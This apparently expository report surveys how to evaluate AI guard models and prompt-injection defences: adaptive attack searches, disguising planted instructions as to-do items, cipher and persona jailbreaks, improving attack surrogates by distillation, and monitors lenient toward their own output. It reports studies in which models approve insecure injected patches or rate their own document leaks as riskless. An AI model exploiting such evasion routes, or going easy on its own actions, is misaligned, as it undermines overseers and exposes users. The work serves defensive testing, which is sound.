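The flip rate averaged 10.9% and ranged from about 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the guards judged answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers labelled 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

A single passage produced most of the effect, so prompt length was probably not the main cause. Asking the GPT-oss models to reason more, or telling the guards how to treat the added context, helped only slightly. The guards also ranked differently depending on the task, with GPT-oss-20B the second most stable at judging requests but the least stable at judging answers.

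Builders should therefore test a guard in the position where it will run, on the kind of text it will receive there. The flip rate needs no labels, so a company can measure it on its own traffic. Removing the documents from the guard's input would avoid the flips, but a guard that has to find instructions planted in those documents needs to read them.

### Revising the attack against the defence

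Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, including special prompts, extra training for the protected model and separate guard models. They used four kinds of search:

- **Gradient-based search** uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success.
- **Evolutionary search** has a language model write variations on the most promising earlier attempts.
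- **Human red-teaming** relies on people, in this case more than 500 participants in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

All four attack methods follow the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring it, keeping the best attempts and revising them. The researchers chose the methods that seemed most suitable for each defence, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

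The results for guard models come from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that also supplied the tasks for testing auto mode's permissions. An evolutionary search made up to 800 attempts at each scenario.

| Guard in front of the agent | Fixed attack, agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, agent on GPT-5 mini | Harmless tasks completed, agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
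|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |

PIGuard gave the most protection in this test, but the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard barely reduced the number of harmless tasks completed, but it stopped almost no attacks. The researchers left out some attack goals when they tested Protect AI's guard, so its higher figure on GPT-5 mini isn't evidence that it helped the attacker. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a guard that flagged them would also have to flag a lot of genuine mail. Three of the four guards are classifiers much smaller than the language models behind Anthropic's chemical-weapons safeguard, so the table shouldn't be taken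 as an estimate for guards like Anthropic's.

People did better than the automated search. For each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people because there were many participants and the search had only one run at each scenario. The best individual among those who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

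The percentage of human submissions that succeed is a poor measure of how well a guard works. When contestants attacked an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of their submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to attack. Different people may have attempted the challenges with and without PromptGuard, or contestants may have practised more on one of the two.

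Ma and colleagues tested how much an attacker with fewer resources could achieve. Their method, AutoDojo, starts with existing attacks and gives a language model six rounds to diagnose what went wrong and write a new version. Each version has to work across several user requests. When PIGuard protected an agent running on GPT-4o mini, none of the fixed attacks succeeded, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's did, compared with 52.4% without a defence. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6% succeeded against PIGuard. The attack success rate against PIGuard therefore depends on the protected model, the tasks and what the attacker can observe.

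An attack's success also depends on how precisely the user states the task. Against GPT-4o mini protected by PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to work through a to-do list. An attacker can then make the planted instruction look like another item on the list. A test that contains only precise requests will therefore make the defence look stronger than it is in ordinary use.

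Defences that restrict what the agent can do held up better than those that look for suspicious text. Progent, which limits the agent to a list of permitted calls, allowed 7.7% of AutoDojo's attacks on GPT-4o mini.

AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack against weak defences, because its rules required it to return something different from its starting examples. A builder should therefore keep the best result from all the attacks tried, and should also attack the complete system. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a set of safeguards that held non-adaptive attacks to 0% success on clearly harmful requests. An attack that targeted the safeguards in turn succeeded 71% of the time, or 33% when they developed it on a substitute system.

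### Should only adaptive tests count?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing claim of robustness requires a strong test against attackers who adapt to the defence. Once a company deploys a defence, attackers can abandon whatever it stops and try something else. Tests that use known attacks are especially poor evidence because developers often use the same examples to design or train the defence. In earlier research on image classifiers, one defence after another did well in its developers' tests and then failed against variants of known attacks.

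Even an adaptive test can't prove that a defence is secure. Testers' failure to break it is stronger evidence if they were skilled and had plenty of time. The hours people spent attacking Constitutional Classifiers are therefore more informative than the system's score on synthetic jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defence works, so that a good result doesn't depend on their ignorance.

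They ask only whether someone can break a defence, and deliberately ignore how difficult or expensive that would be. They don't regard a defence as truly secure if an attacker could defeat it with a day's use of a cluster of ordinary AI hardware.

Service operators have good reason to care about that cost. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns attempts to copy a model by training on its answers, lists several limits on an attacker's queries, including money, usage quotas, the provider's ability to recognise and close suspicious accounts, and the attacker's skill at getting round such measures. Lakera, a security company, reports that blocking users after four suspicious prompts made its test applications much more secure without greatly affecting usability.

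Limits of this kind can also be harder to evade by rewording. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), researchers had Gemini paraphrase known attacks on simulated applications. This cut a phrase-matching filter's block rate by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for attempts to extract the application's hidden instructions. Limits on the use of the application remained just as effective, since they don't depend on what the attacker writes.

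Nasr and colleagues' own results give an idea of what an account ban could achieve. Where the search succeeded against the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 tries without a guard and 46 with PIGuard. Suppose a guard flags 90% of an attacker's tries and the company closes an account after four flags. Each account then allows an average of

$$\frac{4}{0.9} \approx 4.4 \text{ tries,}$$

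so 46 tries would require about ten accounts. That might deter a casual attacker, but probably not a criminal group. The same rule could also catch innocent users. With a false positive rate of 1%, someone who sends only harmless messages will collect four flags after about 400 of them, so the company would have to count flags over a short period.

Bans and query limits work best against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the account holder. In a prompt injection, the account belongs to the victim, so closing it would punish the wrong person. The attacker can also practise on a downloaded copy of the guard, where the company's limits don't apply, or use the same attack on thousands of inboxes, which makes the effort of practising small for each one. Attackers may not need much practice either, since AutoDojo got past PIGuard with only six rounds of revision.

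It is useful to report how the success rate rises with the number of tries, because the effort an attack takes matters. Testing against a fixed list of attacks isn't enough, because it doesn't measure how much effort a new attack would take. If a single success could be catastrophic, the most important result is whether anyone can find an attack that works. For a service that mainly faces opportunists, a defence that makes attacks take ten times as much effort may be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it.

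### Measuring the harmless work lost

A builder has to measure false alarms at the same threshold used to test attacks, because otherwise the two results describe different defences. Nasr and colleagues point out that the little protection offered by the guards they tested might disappear if someone adjusted them to block no more than an acceptable amount of harmless text.

The usual measure of a defence's harm to ordinary use is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, but a defence can do damage without refusing anything. A filter may delete a paragraph that the agent needs, or a new instruction in the prompt may make the protected model less useful. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), the research behind Lakera's result, therefore treats the effect on users as part of any security evaluation. For an agent, the simplest test is to count the tasks it completes with and without the defence.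 In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard and Protect AI reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. Among defences that restrict actions, DRIFT, which limits the agent to a plan derived from the user's request, cut completion on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%, while Progent never reduced completion by more than 7 percentage points.

An average can hide the harmless cases that a guard handles worst. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) looks for these by comparing harmless inputs that contain a suspicious-looking word with harmless inputs that don't:

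$$\text{refusal gap} = \text{refusal rate with the word} - \text{refusal rate without it}$$

If a guard refuses 2% of ordinary emails but 20% of harmless emails containing the word "override", the gap is 18 points. The overall false positive rate might still be close to 2% because few emails contain that word, but a company whose staff discuss manual overrides every day would find the guard unusable.

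The builder should also record the added cost and delay. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that papers proposing defences, and benchmarks comparing those defences, usually measure only some of the side effects. A builder choosing between published defences will probably have to rerun at least part of this test.

### Finding out what stopped the attack

The protected model may refuse an attack without the guard's help, so a low attack success rate doesn't show how much the guard contributed. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the fixed attack never succeeded against the agent running on GPT-5 mini, with or without a guard. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Any guard for these models would have appeared to work. The 0 successes in 720 attempts against Claude Code's auto mode likewise don't show how much the guard contributed.

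*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures what share of a system's refusals come from the guard. When the guard blocks a prompt, the system returns a fixed message in place of the model's answer, so the two kinds of refusal are easy to tell apart:

$$\text{guard share} = \frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

The guard's share of refusals varied widely. In one case, the protected model made every refusal. In another, the guard made 99% of them, and attack success fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48%. When a guard stops fewer attacks, the protected model can refuse many of the ones it misses, so the published attack success rate may hardly change.

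But a high guard share doesn't prove the guard is useful. Suppose a guard blocks 80 of 100 attacks, the model refuses 15 and 5 succeed. The guard share is 80/95, or 84%. If the model would also have refused 78 of the 80 that the guard blocked, removing the guard would raise successes only from 5 to 7. The builder can learn this only by running the same attacks with the guard switched off.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) did both in *ChannelGuard*. They tested systems in which several models pass work to one another, and traced which layer first stopped each of 90 attacks hidden in tool results or stored notes. They then added their own defence, which compares each sentence passed between the models with a list of 20 attack phrases. The table gives results for three of the five models.

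| Model and arrangement | Stopped by the added defence | Stopped by the cloud provider's filter | Handled safely by the model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no added defence | – | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5, with ChannelGuard | 32 | 22 | 36 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, no added defence | – | none in use | 84 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, with ChannelGuard | 90 | none in use | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | – | none in use | 90 | 0 |
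| Llama 3.1 8B, with ChannelGuard | 90 | none in use | 0 | 0 |

ChannelGuard stopped all 90 attacks on Llama, but the model had already handled all 90 safely without the defence, so it prevented no successful attacks. On Qwen, it prevented six. A builder who looked only at the trace would give the defence equal credit on both models.

ChannelGuard made a much clearer difference when the user's own message contained the attack. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 3% on Qwen and from 77% to 10% on Llama. But attacks reworded to avoid the listed phrases succeeded 60% of the time on Qwen and 57% on Llama, almost the same as without the defence. Each figure comes from only 30 cases, so small differences mean little, but the loss of protection against reworded attacks is too large to dismiss.

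Hossain and colleagues call protection that comes from the model or the cloud provider "borrowed safety", because the application's developer doesn't control it. Borrowed safety still protects users, but it may vanish when the developer changes model or provider. In their tests, attacks in the user's message succeeded about a third of the time against GPT-5 behind Microsoft's filter, and about four-fifths of the time against Qwen or Llama without a filter. Attacks through tools and notes rarely or never succeeded in either setup. After such a change, the developer should repeat the tests with the guard on and off, and redo the adaptive attacks, because those written against the old model may no longer be the strongest.

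## Checking whether the same input fools both models

A builder can check whether a guard and the model it protects share a weakness by measuring transfer, which is how well an attack developed on one model works on another. The models' origins also give some indication of whether they share one.

### How two models come to share a weakness

The most direct cause of shared weaknesses is a common base model. Most companies don't train a language model from scratch. They fine-tune a released one, which means continuing its training on examples of their own task. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flaws survive this process. The researchers fine-tuned eight released chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. Jailbreaks developed on a released model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks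 developed on unrelated models did. Depending on the base model, a standard attack developed on the released model succeeded on 9% to 40% of requests to the fine-tuned versions. With full access to the fine-tuned versions, the same attack succeeded on 30% to 70%.

Tan and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations of a released Llama 2 model to predict which jailbreaks would carry over to a descendant not used to train the probe. From about the 15th layer onwards, the probe was right about 75% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence, because always predicting failure would do as well if only a quarter of the jailbreaks carried over. But the probe's accuracy improved with depth, whereas a constant guess would be equally accurate at every layer. Some of what makes a jailbreak carry over therefore seems to be present in the base model before fine-tuning.

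A common base can affect all three relations described at the start: between a guard and the model it protects, between two guards, and between an attacker's downloaded surrogate and its target. However, the descendants in this study all answered requests, whereas a guard only gives a verdict, so the study doesn't show how many jailbreaks would carry over from a chat model to a guard built on the same base.

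Models built on different base models can still share a flaw if their training data overlaps. Bassani and Sanchez suspected this when requests written in cipher got past guard models from several companies. Overlapping data mainly causes guard models to share flaws with each other, since they learn the same task from similar examples.

Developers also train models on other models' outputs, often to make a small model imitate a large one. This process, called distillation, can affect all three relations. Developers may train a guard on examples generated by models related to the one it protects, as Anthropic did, or train two guards on the same model's outputs. An attacker can also use distillation to make a surrogate more like its target.

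Similar safety training is a less obvious cause, and the best evidence for it comes from image classifiers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made changes to images that were too small for people to notice, and tested whether a change computed for one classifier also fooled another. They compared two classifiers with the same architecture (the arrangement of a network's parts), only one of which had been trained to resist such changes. With the simplest attack, changes computed for the ordinary classifier fooled the resistant one 0.4% of the time, and changes computed for the resistant classifier fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Among four resistant classifiers with different architectures, the same attack transferred 5.8% of the time on average.

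The difference looks tiny because the resistant classifiers were hard to fool. Even attacks computed directly for each of them succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Attacks transferred from one resistant classifier to another were nearly a fifth as successful as direct attacks, compared with about a hundredth for attacks transferred from the non-resistant classifier.

Transfer was much higher among purifiers (programs that clean an image before a classifier processes it), averaging 80.4%. All the purifiers in that test passed their images to the same classifier, which may have helped the attack. The shared classifier can't be the whole explanation, because attacks computed with weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones. If text models behave the same way, similar safety training would matter most when guards are placed one behind the other and when attackers practise on a public model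 that had the same training as their target.

The last cause is the tendency to follow instructions found in text, which developers train into almost every language model. It can affect any guard or action reviewer that has to read the attacker's text. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), written for HiddenLayer, a firm that sells security products, found that one attack could compromise both a model and a judge of the same type. Choosing a defender from another company doesn't remove this cause, because that company's models probably have the same tendency. This shared tendency also gives an attacker's surrogate something in common with any target. A probe only calculates a score, so it can't follow instructions, but the activations it reads come from a model that can.

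### Similar representations and transfer

Most of these causes could make two models process text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested whether such similarity predicts transfer. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 adversarial inputs on 20 open models. They counted each pair of models twice, because an attack may transfer better in one direction than the other, which gave 20 × 19 = 380 pairs.

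A model's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that the input produces. Nobody can compare two models' activations number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the same position can mean different things. The researchers instead compared which prompts each model represents as close together. For each of $N$ harmless prompts $x_i$, let $\mathcal{N}_k^A(x_i)$ be the $k$ other prompts whose representations are nearest to it in model A, and define $\mathcal{N}_k^B(x_i)$ in the same way for model B. The similarity of the two models is the average overlap between these sets:

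$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\left|\mathcal{N}_k^A(x_i)\cap \mathcal{N}_k^B(x_i)\right|}{k}$$

Suppose there are five prompts, about bread, cake, yeast, taxes and mortgages, and $k$ is 2. Model A's nearest neighbours for the bread prompt are cake and yeast, while model B's are cake and taxes. They share one neighbour out of two, so this prompt scores 0.5. If the other four prompts score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the similarity is 3.5/5, or 0.7. The researchers rarely found a similarity above 0.5 between real models from different families.

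Highly similar pairs never showed weak transfer. This is useful to a builder because measuring similarity takes only harmless prompts and can give a warning before anyone has written an attack. But dissimilar pairs aren't necessarily safe. Transfer also depended on how strong the jailbreak was on the model it came from, so a strong attack may work on a model with quite different representations. Measuring similarity also requires access to both models' activations, which customers of a closed model don't usually have.

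Similar models may also have had similar safety training, so comparing pairs can't show that similar representations cause transfer. To test causation, Angell and colleagues made models more alike through distillation. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B. Each student trained on answers to about 52,000 harmless requests, along with its own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep its safeguards. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, and the pair with Gemma had the largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42.

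The researchers then took the jailbreaks that worked well on each student and measured how well they worked on its teacher. Transfer increased in all three pairs, however strictly the researchers defined "worked well". New attacks developed on the students also transferred better after distillation than before. Because the teachers had not changed during the experiment, the students must have become better surrogates, even though they had never learned from a teacher's answer to a harmful request.

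This is stronger evidence of causation than the comparison of 380 pairs, but it comes from only three pairs. Transfer also didn't rise in step with similarity, which jumped early in training and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but distillation may also have changed something else that affects transfer.

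The experiment should worry companies that keep their models closed, because an attacker can improve a surrogate with their models' answers to harmless questions, which a guard has no reason to block. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers need safeguards outside the protected model and give Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as an example. Yet Anthropic builds those classifiers from Claude models. If similar representations cause attacks to transfer, a guard may share the protected model's weaknesses even when it runs separately. The size of this problem is unclear, because the study measured harmful answers from chat models, not wrong verdicts from guards.

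### Transfer between defended models

In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. They then searched for a single piece of text that would make the model follow a planted instruction across many different prompts. The best text worked 75.3% of the time on prompts not used in the search. The same text also worked 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a released model that combines the newer Llama 3.1 with an improved version of the defence.

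The team had also trained SecAlign into Mistral and Qwen models, but attacks built on those surrogates succeeded 0% of the time on Meta's model. A common base seems to have mattered more here than common safety training. In Wang and colleagues' image tests, by contrast, a common architecture did little to help attacks transfer without similar training. With about 200 test prompts, as in the Llama test, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

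A standard attack developed on the defended Llama 3 model also transferred 0% of the time, even within the family. The attack had already failed on the Llama 3 model itself, so this result is not evidence that the two models have separate weaknesses. A transfer test is informative only if the attack works on the model it was developed on.

Guards that screen images gave a very different result. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made tiny changes to harmless photographs so that a guard would block them. The changes worked in 75.6% to 85.9% of attempts against the guard they were computed for, but in only 0.7% to 3.7% of attempts against three other guards. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the guards' vision encoders, the components that turn an image into activations. The changes rarely transferred even between LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, which come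 from the same project.

These low figures support only a limited conclusion. The attack causes false alarms, so it doesn't show whether a harmful image that gets past one guard would also get past another. The team also had no reason to make the attack transfer to other guards, because it imagined a company that wanted to sabotage a competitor's guard and keep its own working. An attacker who wanted to fool several guards might succeed more often.

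### Why the kind of attack matters

Where the attack operates partly explains these differences. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on data that different models all receive, such as text or pixels, from attacks on one model's internal representations. This matters because two models can produce identical outputs while storing information differently.

For example, suppose one network stores the numbers (3, 1) and outputs the first minus the second, while another stores them as (1, 3) and outputs the second minus the first. Both output 2, and both will respond identically to any change in the original input. But if an attacker directly adds 1 to the first stored number in each network, the first network's output rises to 3 and the second's falls to 1.

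The experiments in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* are consistent with this. Attacks on the internal representations of image classifiers and language models succeeded against the targeted models but did not transfer to other models. For models that read both images and text, attacks on the images did transfer. Attacks on these models' representations could also transfer, but only when the representations were structured similarly enough.

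Shi and colleagues' attack falls between the two kinds. It changes pixels, which every guard receives, but it chooses the changes according to how one encoder represents unsafe images. Its failure on guards with other encoders is therefore unsurprising. If all four guards had used the same encoder, the attack might have been much more successful. A builder who wants two independent image guards should check which encoder each uses, because two products with different names may contain the same one.

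Angell and colleagues found that, among jailbreaks written in ordinary language, those that ask the model to adopt a persona transferred between models far more often than those that use a cipher. They suggest that persona attacks exploit ways of representing language that many models share, while cipher attacks depend on quirks of particular models.

This is compatible with Bassani and Sanchez's finding that enciphered requests reliably evaded every guard they tested, because a cipher attack requires different things from a guard and a protected model. The protected model has to understand the cipher to give the attacker a useful answer, while a guard fails if it doesn't understand it. A cipher can therefore work poorly against many chat models and still get past many guards. Cipher attacks are most dangerous when a capable protected model sits behind a small guard, because the model is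 then more likely to understand text that the guard can't. The problem in that case is a gap in ability, not a shared flaw, so a guard of equal ability from the same family might do better than a weak guard from another one.

### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

Attacks are expensive to develop, so it would be convenient to judge how alike two models are from their ordinary mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public ranking by Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford ranking. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

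$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{questions on which both chose the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions that both answered wrongly}}$$

If two models both miss 100 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60 of them, their agreement is 0.60. The measure leaves out correct answers because two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer at an average rate of 0.60 on Helm, compared with 0.33 if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had more options, the rate was 0.423 compared with 0.127. Nearly every pair exceeded the random rate. That baseline is rather low, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance.

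Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature adds to a pair's agreement.

| Pair of models | Agreement on Hugging Face | Agreement on Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Added if both come from the same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 0.076 | no data |
| Added if both are well above average in accuracy (one standard deviation) | 0.050 | 0.135 |

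Origin mattered more among the open models on Hugging Face, while accuracy mattered much more on Helm. Two strong models from different companies may therefore share more mistakes than two average models from one company. This may be because accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on questions that mislead almost everyone. Some of those questions may have a wrong official answer. A builder can't assume that the best models from two companies will make very different mistakes. The same overlap can distort grading, because a model acting as a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself.

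Agreement can also suggest that two models are related in a way nobody has announced. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

However, this is only indirect evidence about attacks. A model usually misses an exam question because it lacks a fact or reasons badly, whereas a jailbreak works on a model that could have refused. Two models might know very different facts and still both follow an instruction planted in an email. Also, nobody chose the exam questions to make both models fail, while an attacker looks for inputs that do. If only one input in 10,000 fools both models, the average overlap is tiny, but an attacker who can search for such inputs may need only one.

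The agreement measure also can't compare two guards directly. A guard has only two possible verdicts, so two guards that are both wrong about an input must have given the same verdict, and their agreement is always 1. The useful measure for guards is how often both are wrong on the same input.

### A check for deployers

A company can test whether its guard shares weaknesses with its protected model as follows:

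1. For each model, record the base model, the main sources of training data, any model whose outputs it learned from, and the kind of safety training it had. If a supplier won't provide this, compare the models' wrong answers on a large set of multiple-choice questions. Agreement close to 1 suggests a close relationship.
2. Choose harmful requests that the guard flags and the protected model refuses when nobody disguises them. Wang and colleagues used a similar control, counting only inputs that every system handled correctly before the attack. Without it, the test would count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.
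3. With the guard off, develop attacks on the protected model and keep those that produce a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues warn that weak graders often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, which makes transfer look more common than it is.
4. Collect the same number of attacks developed on a model unrelated to the protected model or to either guard in the next step. They should be of the same kinds and work about equally well on that model, since both factors affect transfer.
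5. Run both sets of attacks past the company's guard and past a guard from another family, with both guards set to the same false positive rate.

The second set of attacks and the second guard are there to separate a shared weakness from a guard that is simply poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each set contains 200 attacks:

| Where the attacks were developed | Missed by the guard from the protected model's family | Missed by the guard from another family |
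|---|---|---|
| On the protected model | 60 | 22 |
| On an unrelated model | 24 | 20 |

The guard from the protected model's family misses 30% of the attacks developed on that model but only 12% of the others. The other guard misses about the same share of both sets. This suggests that the first guard shares a weakness with the protected model. If it had missed 60 attacks in each set, it would more likely be a weak guard in general, and the company would need a better one, whatever its family.

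The company should also run the test in the other direction, by developing attacks on the guard and trying them on the protected model. This matters most for guards that anyone can download. For an agent, the test should include planted instructions as well as harmful requests, since two models might share a weakness to one but not the other.

Even if few attacks transfer in either direction, the company should have testers search for inputs that fool both models at once. An attack developed on one model works on the other only by luck, but a real attacker can revise the same text until it works on both.

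## Checking whether a model is lenient toward its own output

A defender that never reads the attacker's text can still misjudge a hijacked model. Suppose a planted email gets the office-move assistant to draft a message that passes private mail to a stranger. The email can't fool a reviewer that reads only the draft. But if the reviewer runs on the same model as the assistant, or on a close relative, the draft resembles the reviewer's own writing, and the reviewer may approve a message it would have blocked from another author.

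### The same action, presented in two ways

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for this leniency. The study kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the model rated an action shown in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply. People use coding agents in much the same way when they ask an agent to check its own work before they accept it.

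In the first main setting, models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how correct the fixes were, and the project's own tests determined whether they were correct. In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that steered the model towards insecure code. They kept only the patches that followed the planted instruction, then asked the model to rate a patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. The third setting used 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. The fourth was a simulated office in which an agent could leak confidential documents.

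The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. A model rating its own work in the same reply therefore misordered about 11 pairs in 100, compared with 1 in the baseline. Most of the loss came from higher ratings for broken patches, while the ratings of working patches rose less.

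Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a genuine leak of documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

The most important result for a defence is that, in one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch that followed a prompt injection if the conversation presented the patch as its own. The ratio doesn't show how many insecure patches would get through, since it could describe a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%. Leniency may not be the only cause, because a model that writes and rates a patch in the same reply has just read the planted comment, which may influence the rating directly. But the first setting showed the same bias without any planted text, so the injection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

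Leniency depended on whether the action appeared in the model's own turn. Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. In a new conversation, ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 among prompts that named the model itself, named another model or gave no author. Extra reasoning didn't consistently help. A reviewer with a separate context, such as the one in Claude Code that never sees the agent's explanations, avoids the worst format, which is a follow-up question in the same conversation. Builders may still be tempted to use that format because it is simple and reuses earlier computation.

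### Why prepared examples understate the problem

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed collection of outputs written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can miss the bias almost entirely. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate patches by GPT-5 that were presented in the conversation as Sonnet's own, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in those formats, the AUROC fell to the 0.92 and 0.89 given above.

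That comparison uses two different models as raters, so some of the gap could come from differences between them. But the researchers also compared many pairs of models, and the inflated ratings were concentrated where the same model had written and rated the patch. The inflation seems to depend on something in the model's own output, as well as on where that output appears in the conversation.

Suppose a developer tests an agent on patches from other models, finds that it rarely scores broken ones above 7, and lets it merge anything it scores higher. In use, the agent rates its own patches and gives the broken ones higher scores than the test suggested. The threshold then lets through more bad code than the developer intended, and the original test doesn't show this.

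The effect can appear even on prepared examples. The models tested had not generated the 200 computer-use scenarios, yet their ratings still shifted. A bias that appears on prepared examples is worth taking seriously, but its absence there is weak evidence that the monitor is safe. The study used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in a long agent session is unknown.

A test that changes only the author's name can similarly miss a model's leniency toward its own output. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company told models that Claude had written a transcript and measured whether their ratings rose. The bias was below 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Since naming the author also had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' tests, a small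 bias on this test doesn't rule out a larger one when the model reviews its own work in the same conversation.

### Similar models and the CAPA measure

Giving the review to another model may not remove the leniency if the two models are alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured likeness with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. For a multiple-choice question $x$, let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. Their observed agreement is the chance that they would pick the same option, averaged over all the questions in a set $D$:

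$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

To allow for answers on which both models are simply right, CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has $n$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

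A value of 0 means that the models agree as much as unrelated models would, and 1 means that they always agree.

For example, suppose two models each answer 8 of 10 five-option questions correctly and put all their probability on one answer. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/4 = 0.65. If they give the same wrong answer to one question and each misses a different second question, they agree on 8 questions, and CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65)/0.35, or 0.43. If they have no missed questions in common, they agree on only 6, and CAPA is −0.14. Both pairs have the same accuracy, but the models in the second pair are better placed to catch each other's mistakes. Unlike the agreement measure in the previous section, CAPA works when there are only two possible verdicts, so a builder can use it to compare guards.

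Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored higher, with 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

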